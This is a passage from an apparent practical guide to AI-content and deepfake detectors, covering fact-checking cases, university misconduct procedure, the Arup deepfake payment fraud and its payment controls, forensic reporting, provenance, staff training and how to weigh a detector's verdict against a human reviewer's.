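WITNESS runs the Force, and its staff chose which cases to describe, so the cases illustrate what experts can add but not how often they are right. The article reports that a video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture was too low in resolution for a conclusive result. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, the detectors' training data did not cover the language. Experts who didn't know the language or the local context had to rely on the tools alone, so they could not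 spot false positives or negatives, and escalating to them added no independent evidence.

Another route is India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024 where the public could send suspicious audio and video (World Economic Forum, 2024). A newsroom needs to know whom to ask before it has a clip and a deadline. WITNESS drew a similar lesson from a 2021 panic in Myanmar over a supposed deepfake that probably wasn't one.

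### What fact-checkers want from the tools

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted a detector to give them information they could check. One wanted to know which second of a video to look at, or where the sound wave showed signs of an edit, so that she could examine it and show it to readers. Seven wanted to know who had built the tool or what data the developers had trained it on, including its languages.

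Several people did not know how to read a confidence score. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said that a percentage alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would value a reason for the doubt, such as a source with a record of retracted papers. Five described running several tools on the same material or taking similar steps to settle a doubtful result. Using several tools helps less if they share a design, as some of the detectors described earlier do.

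Cost affects which checks fact-checkers can make. A Nigerian journalist said his organisation couldn't afford the premium features of some monitoring tools. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid detectors so that her readers could repeat her checks. That is a good principle, but it may reduce accuracy, because free detectors did far worse than commercial ones in Chandra and colleagues' tests. A newsroom could use a paid detector to decide whether to keep investigating, and then publish evidence that readers can check, such as the original clip or a map of the location.

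If a recording is in a language that the detector's developers don't mention, a newsroom should find a native speaker before it runs the detector. Fact-checkers who worked in languages other than English found many tools less reliable, and the Nigerian journalist said that most did not understand African accents. In one of the Force's cases, a Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a supposed recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, was authentic.

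Speed may be a weaker argument for detectors than their developers hope. Solopova (2025), in *From Trust to Truth*, interviewed fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, who said that human analysts still identified deepfakes faster and better than AI tools. This is their own impression, and people do badly in experiments when they judge clips without context. But professionals usually have context, and they may be describing the speed of the whole check, including the search for the source. Fact-checkers at VoxUkraine in Ukraine found that flags were usually right, but that tools missed fakes a person would easily catch and performed much worse on screenshots. A newsroom with similar experience should treat a flag as a reason to look harder and should never stop checking because a tool found nothing.

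New tools can also take years to become useful. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told Solopova that it still could not fully use the detector from a project that had run for three or four years. Users of the plugin that Milner and colleagues describe were fairly satisfied with its new assistant, rating it 3.56 out of 5, but the 72 respondents were attending a fact-checkers' conference and some worked for AFP, which helped build the plugin.

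### A flagged essay at a university

An essay has no location to check and usually no earlier copy online, so the independent evidence has to come from the student. This makes the inquiry uncomfortable and easy to do badly.

The lecturer can begin by talking to the student about the work, asking, for example, why they chose one argument over another, where they found a source, or what a term in the third paragraph means. The aim is to test the student's knowledge of the essay, not their sincerity, because people are poor at detecting lies. A student who is nervous, or who wrote the essay two months ago, may answer badly without having cheated, so good answers should count in the student's favour more than poor answers count against them. The lecturer should write down the questions and answers, because a hearing may later depend on them.

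The second source of evidence is the writing process. Programs such as Google Docs can keep a version history, a series of dated copies that show the document growing. Suppose that 60% of honest students can produce a full history, but only 6% of those who handed in AI text can. Of the 189 flagged essays in the example, about 64 would come with a history, and only five of those would be AI-written. A full history therefore lowers the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written from 48% to 8%. Under the costs assumed earlier, an inquiry is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 10%, so the university should close these cases.

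A missing history is much weaker evidence. The flagged essays without one would include 85 written by AI and 40 genuine ones, a 68% chance of AI use. Some honest students write in programs that keep no history, or draft in one file and paste the result into another. In England and Wales, universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the accusation must be more likely true than not. A panel that applied that standard to the flag and the missing history alone would punish 40 honest students along with the 85 who had cheated.

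Lecturers can change this by telling everyone at the start of the course to write in a program that saves versions. If 95% of honest students then have a version history, only about five honest students in the example would have none. The chance that a flagged essay without a history is AI-written would rise to about 94%, assuming that students who used AI are no more likely than before to have a history. The university would still need to ask the remaining students why they have no drafts, since there may be a good reason, such as a broken laptop.

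If the case goes to a hearing, the panel should not include the lecturer who raised it. The student needs to see everything the panel will see, including the detector's report, the threshold and the known error rates. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, advises that the burden of proof is on the university. Students can therefore use version histories to clear themselves, but not having one should not count against them. An appeal should go to new people who can consider new evidence, such as a notebook found after the hearing.

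Universities that have switched off their detectors can follow the same procedure, because a lecturer's doubt can start it as easily as a flag.

### The Arup payments

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues. The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024 that does not name the company. It began with an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions.

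According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. Kong, in *Everyone looked real*, reports that police found everyone else in the meeting was fake. Police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips, so nobody in the meeting could respond to the employee. After giving the instructions, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post.

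Accounts differ on small points. For example, Macao Government guidance mentions a text message and several employees, while the Hong Kong reply describes an email and one person. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a live impersonation, probably referring to this case, but they seem to be wrong that it was live. Arup says the fraudsters did not compromise any of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). The investigation was still open as of late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

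According to the Macao notice, the deception came to light only when staff contacted head office. This was an ordinary check, made after the money had gone. The table lists the points at which a control could have worked earlier without a detector.

| Control | How it would have worked at Arup | Would it have stopped the payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | The employee rings the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory before the first transfer | Almost certainly, if he got through |
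| Dual approval | A second person must release each transfer and confirms it with head office separately | Very probably, but not if that person relied on the employee's account of the meeting |
| New-payee check | Nobody can pay a new account without a contract or invoice that a colleague has checked | Probably, unless staff accepted secrecy as a reason to skip it |
| Limit on new payees | Payments to new accounts stop at a set total until a manager reviews them | Not the first payment, but most of the money |
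| Question in the meeting | The employee asks something and waits for the answer | Probably, because a recording can't answer, but a live fake could |

If the 15 transfers were roughly equal, each was worth about HK$13 million, and a limit that forced a review after the second transfer would have saved about HK$173 million.

The first four controls work whether or not anyone notices the fake. The fifth depends on the quality of the fake, as do several tips from Hong Kong's police, such as asking callers to turn their heads and watching for distortions. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, passes on similar police advice, including speaking to the caller in another language. These methods rely on a person instead of software to detect the fake, and they will probably become less useful as live fakes improve. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source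 software, though it was not very convincing. The police advice also includes agreeing on a secret code word, which holds up better because even a perfect copy of someone's face doesn't reveal the word.

Call-backs have to be required by rule, because staff may not act on their suspicions. The Arup employee had suspicions but set them aside. Fraudsters also try to keep people from checking. A police officer quoted in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* said that scammers typically claim to be very busy and leave the meeting right after giving instructions, so that victims don't ask questions. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* lists secrecy, extreme urgency and a new payee or country as warning signs. A company can require a call-back based on the payment's amount and payee, which staff can't argue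 about. The rule also protects junior employees, who would otherwise have to tell a senior manager that they doubted the face on the call was his.

U.S. Bank advises companies to confirm a request by calling the executive back on an official number or by company email. Email would have worked at Arup, where the fraudsters were not inside the systems, but it would fail if fraudsters had taken over the executive's mailbox. The bank also recommends dual approval, so that no one person can request, approve and carry out a transfer. The Hong Kong reply mentions only one person giving authorisation. A second approver should make their own call to head office, because they add little if they rely on the first approver's description of a convincing meeting.

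These controls cover much more than deepfakes, including fraudulent emails with no audio or video, which a deepfake detector could not flag. International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (2026) reports that the chief executive of a Singapore-based firm sent $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the chairman on WhatsApp. Calling the chairman on a number the company already held would have been the right check, whatever the messages contained. IC3, the FBI's reporting centre for internet crime, puts 2025 losses at $3 billion for business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to redirect payments.

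A call-back delays an honest payment when the executive is on a plane, so the company needs a deputy who can confirm it. A call-back confirms only that the right person wants the payment. A bank's customer may want to send money to someone who is deceiving them, so the bank also has to ask about the payment itself, including who the payee is and how the customer met them.

An employee who runs a live check should also control the channel, choosing any new one from contact details on file. A person who blames a glitch and tries to switch to another means of communication during verification is a warning sign, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. In an alert on deepfake fraud against financial institutions, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, asks banks to add the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" to suspicious activity reports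 on such cases. Investigators can then find related reports from different banks.

### A forensic examiner's report

Police and courts can wait longer than a newsroom, and they need a conclusion that others can test. An examiner first calculates the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then works on a copy. Another examiner can later use the hash to confirm they have the same file.

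The examiner then looks at several kinds of evidence, which can include how the device or program structured the file, whether the background noise is continuous, how the voice compares with known recordings, and a detector's score. The question also needs to be precise. When the Force received a recording of a Georgian cleric, Dorote Yurashvili, apparently withdrawing his support for protests, fact-checkers wanted to know both whether AI had made it and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. These are separate questions because an impersonator could make a recording without AI.

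Forensic guidelines address uncertainty by having the examiner compare two explanations. Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline on evaluative reports, the examiner assesses how probable the findings would be under each side's account. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio from the section on scores. An examiner might report that the findings are about 50 times as probable if the recording is synthetic as if it is genuine. The examiner leaves the prior odds, and so the final probability, to the court, which knows about the other evidence.

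One team on a Force case used much the same method on a recording that allegedly caught the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the media. The experts generated an AI version of Claure's voice and compared it with the recording. Comparing a recording with both a clone and genuine samples lets the examiner assess whether it is more like AI-generated or real speech, whereas a detector gives a single score that depends on the mix of samples used to test it but doesn't show that mix. The method needs advanced skills and enough genuine speech, which is hard to find for people who rarely speak in public.

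A second examiner should then review the work. The review is most useful if the reviewer examines the file before reading the first conclusion, just as a radiologist's independent reading is more useful than a countersignature. The report should also state what each examiner looked at. In one of the Force's cases, some experts chose not to watch extremely graphic footage and relied on the tools. Several tools agreed, which was reassuring, but they could have shared a weakness, so a reader of a report on the case would need to know which conclusions rested on the tools alone.

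This takes time, about three months in the Pikesville case. A newsroom that has already reported on the clip can report that an examination is under way, and has to be ready to correct the story when the result arrives.

### Where provenance records help

A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin that travels with the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA creates a record of what made the file and what edits followed, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and see whether the content still matches the hash. The plugin from AFP and Sheffield includes a tool for reading these records.

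A valid record of a file's origin and edits can replace much of the detector's work. A newsroom that receives a photograph signed by a news agency's camera does not have to guess from the pixels whether AI made it, though it still has to decide whether to trust the agency. An image generator's signed statement that it made a picture is stronger evidence than any detector's flag, since hardly anyone would forge one. In other cases, the record explains a flag. A complete record of the Georgian court video would have listed the blur and the red circle as edits.

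Most of the cases in this section lack provenance records. Social media platforms can remove metadata when people upload files, and screenshots and re-recordings create new files with no history. Wojciak and anlen wrote at the end of 2025 that provenance was still far from widely or consistently adopted. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a clip is fake. If 5% of genuine clips reach a newsroom with a record and no fakes do, a fake clip is only about 1.05 times as likely as a genuine one to lack a record.

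A signed photograph with a valid record can show a staged scene. The record also doesn't cover captions added later, so the newsroom still has to check the place and time.

Essays and phone calls ordinarily have no signed record. A version history can partly substitute for one when checking an essay, though the student controls the account. A company can do better for payments by accepting an instruction only when the executive enters it in the payment system under their own login. Then a video call could not authorise a payment, however convincing it was. The fraudsters at Arup never got into its internal systems, so they could not have entered the instruction.

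## Training staff and measuring the results

An organisation that adopts a detector can train its staff to spot fakes themselves, to recognise where the tool goes wrong, or to carry out follow-up checks when it flags something. Most of the evidence is about spotting fakes, where training has produced modest gains that may not last.

### Spotting fakes by eye and ear

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five ways of teaching people to recognise AI-generated images. They gave each of 1,200 people in the United States one kind of training or none. Participants then judged 15 images, ten of them fake, and judged a different 15 two weeks later.

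| Training | Fakes recognised straight after | Genuine images recognised straight after | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Ten rounds of right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

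The tips described common faults such as merged fingers, glossy skin and inaccurate shadows. Straight after training, only the tips, with or without pictures, significantly raised the share of fakes recognised. Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than untrained people. Nearly a third of the participants had dropped out by then, and the study was too small to rule out a lasting gain of about five points from the tips.

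Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people more suspicious of genuine images, but their data leave this uncertain. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised four points fewer genuine images than people with no training, with a margin of error from a one-point gain to a nine-point loss. At the rates in the table, if a picture desk checked 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, untrained staff would recognise 61 fakes and wrongly suspect 144 genuine images. Staff who had seen the illustrated tips would recognise 74 fakes and wrongly suspect 180 genuine images. About 30% of each group's suspicions would be right. The tips would mainly make it safer to believe staff who say an image is genuine, because the share of fakes among the images they pass would fall from 4.9% to 3.5%.

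Most of the example images in the training came from DALL-E 3, an image generator released in 2023, as did some of the test images. The gain carried over to new pictures, but the trial can't show whether it would carry over to images from generators that no longer merge people's fingers.

Feedback works better when people see the same clips again. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them fake, and gave the right answer after each judgement. When the participants judged the same videos again in a new order, their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. With 40 videos from a second collection, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. Almost all of the gain came from missing fewer fakes, and the share of genuine videos that people called fake hardly changed.

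Participants may have learned what fakes look like, or they may have remembered some of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which, because nobody judged new clips after the feedback. Geissler and colleagues tested feedback on new images and found no gain, which makes memory the likelier explanation, though images and videos may differ. Everyone finished the first collection, and received feedback on 40 videos, before starting the second. They still began the second with lower accuracy than the first. The second collection had more varied lighting and poses and may have been harder, but there is no sign that the earlier feedback helped much.

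Even after learning the right answer for every video, participants got about a third wrong the second time. In the first collection, they reversed 18% of the judgements they had originally got right. They also rated their confidence at about 77% on average, but their accuracy was about 65%.

Training might do more good by steering people away from misleading clues. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 young adults to judge whether short videos of public figures were real and tick the clues they had used. People who relied on facial appearance correctly identified 84% of the deepfakes. Those who relied on production quality identified only 48% and were overconfident, while those who relied on sound quality identified 49%. People chose their own clues, so these figures don't prove that teaching someone to look at faces would raise their accuracy to 84%.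 They still give good reason to tell staff that a crisp or grainy picture is poor evidence either way.

A newsroom could reasonably spend half an hour training staff with illustrated tips before an election, and replace the examples when new generators appear. It shouldn't assume that staff who took the course last year can still recognise AI-generated content.

### Teaching staff where the tool goes wrong

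The simplest way to teach staff about a tool's errors is to warn them to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning in four experiments with 131 people, some in a laboratory at Paderborn University and some online. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or fake. They first worked alone and then, in a later session, saw verdicts they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the verdicts, so they knew which were wrong.

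One group read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, and that they should use its verdicts. The other group received the same information, with advice to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The average was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. For a person who doesn't favour either answer, those scores correspond to being right about 68% and 82% of the time.

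People who had read the warning gained slightly less from the advice (0.85 compared with 0.89), a difference of about half a percentage point in accuracy. Peters and Scharlau describe the result as no change, with a small tendency to do worse. The warning helped in only one of the four experiments.

The acceptance rates suggest why the warning didn't help. People given the warning accepted 44.2% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 46.0% without it. They also accepted fewer of the right ones, 85.1% compared with 85.9%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they were real, then for every 1,000 verdicts from a tool that is right nine times in ten, people given the warning would accept about two fewer wrong verdicts and about seven fewer right ones. A general warning gives staff no way to tell which verdicts are wrong, so they may discount all of them a little.

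The warning also said that human intuition could help people spot the AI's errors. That advice is doubtful for deepfakes, because people's unaided judgements of them are often close to chance. A warning that stays on screen might work better. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown throughout the task did reduce over-reliance.

More specific training would teach staff when their own tool fails. A reporter could learn that the detector often passes re-recorded fakes as genuine, and a lecturer that it is unreliable on short answers. Both could then check for those conditions before reading the score. An organisation can use its own tests for this training by showing staff 20 verdicts, including the tool's typical mistakes, and asking which they would doubt and why.

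There is little direct evidence that this kind of lesson works, so it makes sense to train half the staff first and then test everyone on new items. If the trained half overrides more of the tool's wrong verdicts without overriding more of its right ones, the lesson is worth giving to the rest.

### Rehearsing the procedure

A call-back works however convincing the fake is, so practising call-backs should prepare staff for new fakes better than learning any list of visual faults. Staff need to rehearse making the call under pressure.

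A company can measure this by sending unannounced test requests and counting how many employees call to verify them. If, for example, 12 of 20 do so at first and 18 of 20 after a rehearsal, the company should repeat the test some months later with different employees and a different story, since staff who have just done an exercise are probably expecting another. Newsrooms could adapt the role-play that researchers used to study journalists, and lecturers could work through old misconduct cases.

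Controlled evidence on rehearsal is scarce, but some exists on changing how people work together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collab*, built a browser tool for marking suspicious videos and tested it with 90 people over seven days. Users drew a box around the part that looked wrong, chose a label, gave a confidence level and could add a reason. The software merged overlapping marks, giving more weight to confident and reliable users, and showed everyone the combined result.

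Participants reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people using a version that didn't merge the marks. This was similar to the gain from written tips on fakes, but people didn't have to remember a lesson because the software was always available. However, the participants were volunteers on an experimental platform, and pooling won't help much with a fake that almost everyone believes, as Soprano and colleagues found with their groups of ten.

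### Losing skill by relying on the tool

Staff who use a tool every day may get worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video as a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

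Once the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to use it or not, according to The Hospitalist. This makes it less likely that doctors chose which patients to use it on, leaving a different mix of patients for the unassisted procedures. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software arrived, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

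Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
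|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, their rate was no longer distinguishable from their starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the estimate is rough. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish study found.

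The other study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, lasted three years. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study covered a single centre and included no beginners, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

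The Polish doctors alternated between procedures with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors lost it altogether and knew they had to manage without it. This difference could matter because the Polish doctors may have let their attention slip when the software was off. An organisation whose detector works on only some files looks more like the Polish case.

It is uncertain how far this applies to deepfakes and AI text, because most people, unlike doctors, have little skill to lose when it comes to recognising AI text. In a newsroom, the skill more at risk is tracing where a clip came from. A reporter who accepts the detector's all-clear for a year may stop asking for original files and lose touch with the people who could supply them. Editors can guard against this by sending a random tenth of clips through the full check with no detector result, which also gives them a continuing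 record of how well staff do without the detector.

### Comparing staff with the tool and staff without it

The benefit of a tool can vary greatly between workplaces, so an organisation can't safely assume that its own staff will benefit as another's did. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a trial in which Danish doctors used GI Genius, the same product the Norwegian doctors used. The trial assigned 795 patients to colonoscopy with or without the software, by a method close to random. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with it and 46.6% without it. The gain was significant among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies but not among the others, roughly the reverse of the Norwegian pattern.

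An organisation needs a baseline before it buys a detection tool. Once everyone uses the tool, it is hard to measure how well staff judge without it, because they have learned to expect a verdict. For the baseline, the organisation gives staff items whose true answers it knows and records their accuracy and the time they take. During a trial of the tool, staff see its verdict on only half of the items, chosen at random.

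Small trials can detect only large differences. If staff alone catch 60% of fakes, a trial needs about 350 fakes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. With 50 in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points either way, so a useless tool could appear to help a lot. A small newsroom could run a joint trial with others that receive similar material.

Test items should come from the organisation's own work, in the form staff receive it. A bank would use recordings from its phone line, and a newsroom would include screenshots and clips that have passed through a messaging app. Genuine items can come from the archive, and staff can make fakes with current generators. The organisation should keep the set secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to it. Staff need new items for each test, because people do better on clips they have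 seen before.

A known test set still can't show what happens on an ordinary working day, when fakes are rare and staff are busy. In daily use, organisations often judge a tool by the items it flags, because those are the ones somebody checks. The table compares two detectors given the same 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips flagged | 12 | 22 |
| Flags that were right | 10 | 18 |
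| Share of flags that were right | 83% | 82% |
| Fakes missed | 10 | 2 |

Staff who check only the flags would think the two about equally good, with A slightly ahead, and would never learn that A had missed half of the fakes.

To find the fakes a detector missed, staff have to check a random sample of the unflagged clips. Detector A left 988 clips unflagged, ten of them fake. If staff check 100 of these, there is about a one-in-three chance that they find no fakes. If they check 300, they would expect to find about three, which would suggest that A missed about ten in total. But three fakes in a sample of 300 are compatible with anything from three to about 25 missed fakes, which would put A's sensitivity somewhere between 29% and 77%. Staff can narrow the range by checking more clips, or by checking a larger share of those that scored just under the threshold and weighting the results accordingly.

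Random checks work only where staff can find out whether AI was used, which is seldom possible for an essay. A university could instead have staff talk briefly with a random sample of all students about their work, as a routine part of the course, though that takes time.

Planted items avoid this problem because their correct answers are already known. Airports use them to keep screeners alert, and they can also show which part of an arrangement fails. Suppose an editor adds 50 fakes to the verification queue over several months and staff stop 36. The detector failed to flag ten of the 14 missed fakes, and reviewers dismissed its flags on the other four. In that case, the detector caused most of the misses, and more training for reviewers would recover at most four fakes. With only 50 items, the true catch rate could be between about 58% and 83%.

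The person who plants the items needs a list of them and the authority to remove any that get through before anyone publishes them or pays money. Universities should submit test essays under dummy accounts, never under a real student's name. Planted fakes test detection of only the kinds that somebody thought to plant, so they complement the random checks.

Staff should log every case in which they overrode the tool, with their first judgement, the tool's verdict, the final decision, the reason and any later evidence that settled the case. Suppose they override 40 verdicts in a year, and later evidence settles 25 of them, 15 in favour of staff and ten in favour of the tool. Among those 25 cases, the overrides produced five more correct decisions than following the tool would have. The log leaves out cases where staff and the tool agreed but were both wrong, which is another reason to check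 some agreed items at random.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the detector version and the fakes used in the test, so the organisation should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or changes its scoring, and whenever a widely used new generator appears. Unlike staff, a detector can be tested again on the same files, provided that the vendor hasn't trained it on them. The organisation can then compare versions item by item.

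The comparison should cover individual items as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 80 of 100 test fakes, but the new one catches 15 that the old one missed and misses 15 that it caught. Staff who had learned where the old version failed will now be wrong about how the tool handles 30 items. They need a new lesson on the tool's errors, and the organisation may need a new threshold. When a new generator appears, testing the tool on 50 fresh fakes from it, compressed in the usual way, is enough to reveal a large drop in detection but not a small one.

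Staff are unlikely to report early that a tool's accuracy is falling. In the Paderborn experiments, the made-up AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, then to 60% and 45%. Participants' trust ratings hardly changed after the first drop and fell clearly only after the later ones. These participants saw a verdict on every item and had no other work. Reviewers who rarely learn the correct answer would probably take longer to notice.

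### When to withdraw a tool

Grounds for withdrawing a tool are easier to agree on before buying it than after people have built their routines around it. The clearest ground is that staff with the tool did no better than staff without it in a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile gain. Others are a false positive rate that exceeds the organisation's limit on its own genuine items, or a much higher false positive rate for one group of people than for others. An organisation should also be ready to stop using the tool if the vendor changes the model without notice, since nobody can then tell which version a test result describes.

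Universities have given several of these reasons, and others that have little to do with accuracy. In *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023), Vanderbilt University objected that Turnitin launched the feature with less than 24 hours' notice, no way to switch it off and no detailed account of how it worked. It also cited wrong flags, bias against non-native writers, and the privacy risk of sending students' work to other detection companies. The university decided to disable the detector after several months of using and testing it, but the guidance gives no error rate for Vanderbilt students' papers.

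The objections about wrong flags and bias now apply less to the best commercial detectors, but the objection that a lecturer can't explain to a student how the software reached its score has weakened less.

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) reports that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student's results were withheld for six months, which shows the harm a long inquiry can cause. The dismissals don't reveal the detector's error rate, because lecturers may have dropped some flags before referring anyone, and upheld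 cases aren't always correct.

Curtin University, in Western Australia, switched off Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026 but kept the company's tool for matching text against existing sources. *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents the change as a way to foster trust and clarity and improve assessment. The university's guide for educators advises against banning AI in unsupervised work, because staff can't reliably detect its use, and forbids them to use other companies' detectors. Staff who want to restrict AI must set supervised assessments. The University of New England switched its detector off in February 2026 on similar grounds. Its students may use AI freely in learning tasks, but they complete the tasks that certify their ability under controlled conditions.

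Universities that keep a detector tend to argue that staff will be better off with one supported tool and clear limits. The *Faculty* guidance from SUNY New Paltz, a State University of New York campus, says that Turnitin's product is designed for student writing and built into the university's learning system. It recommends against detectors that the campus doesn't license. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells staff that a score is "information, not an indictment". Colorado State University was more cautious when the feature arrived. Its *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* says the university held the tool back so that a faculty group could review it and recommend whether to adopt it.

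Where a course allows some use of AI, a correct flag from a text detector doesn't show that the student broke a rule. This may now be the strongest reason to withdraw a detector, because flags are more likely to be correct when more submissions contain AI-written text. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* reports a detection company's figures for October 2025 to April 2026, in which 10% of submissions contained more than 80% AI-written content.

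Switching off the detector solves less if the university still forbids AI in take-home essays, because lecturers will still suspect some students of using it, and their judgement is often wrong. The university should test its lecturers' unaided judgement as carefully as it would have tested the software.

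## What to do when the tool and the person disagree

A detection tool and its reviewer will regularly disagree about whether an item is genuine. The organisation's rule can be to follow the reviewer, follow the tool, let another reviewer decide, or wait for new evidence. PRAIM's safety net followed the reviewer, since the radiologist could reject an alert. The best rule depends mainly on how often the tool and the reviewer are each right when they disagree, which can differ greatly from how often they are right overall.

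### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a verification desk receives 1,000 clips, of which 200 are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the genuine clips (its specificity), so its false positive rate is 5%. The reviewer catches 60% of the fakes and passes 70% of the genuine clips. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the clips divide as follows.

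| Who suspects the clip | Fakes | Genuine clips | Chance that it is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 108 | 12 | 90% |
| Only the tool | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Only the person | 12 | 228 | 5% |
| Neither | 8 | 532 | 1.5% |

When the tool and the reviewer disagree, the probability that a clip is fake depends heavily on which of them is suspicious. In the calculation from the section on scores, the odds of a fake start at 1 to 4. The tool flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine clips, and the reviewer passes fakes 0.57 times as often as genuine ones. When only the tool is suspicious, multiplying these three figures gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a 72% probability. When only the reviewer is suspicious, the suspicion doubles the starting odds, but the tool's all-clear cuts them to about a tenth, leaving a 5% probability.

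Now suppose a new generator appears and the tool drops to the reviewer's level, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%. A disputed clip then has a 22% chance of being fake, whether the tool or the reviewer flagged it, which is close to the 20% the desk started with. The number of disputed clips rises from 340 to 432. A desk that sees more disagreements should therefore test the tool again, though a change in the incoming clips could also be the cause.

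When fakes are rare, a reviewer who calls a clip genuine can be more likely to be right than a tool that flags it, even if the tool is far more accurate overall. If only 2% of the clips were fake, a clip that the original, accurate tool flagged and the reviewer called genuine would have a 17% chance of being fake. With these error rates, the reviewer is more likely to be right about such clips whenever fakes make up less than about 9% of all the clips.

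By the thresholds worked out earlier, a university that needs 95% certainty shouldn't accuse a student when it is 72% certain, or even when the lecturer and the tool agree and it is 90% certain. A bank that holds any payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud should hold every payment on which the tool and the person disagree, whichever of them flagged it.

### When they make the same mistakes

The reviewer and the detector may both tend to flag blurred faces, or miss the same polished fakes. Suppose each is as accurate overall as before, but the reviewer now misses 14 of the 20 fakes that the detector misses, instead of eight. The reviewer also wrongly suspects 26 of the 40 genuine clips that the detector wrongly flags, instead of 12.

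| Who suspects the clip | Chance of a fake if mistakes are unrelated | Chance of a fake if they share many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 81% |
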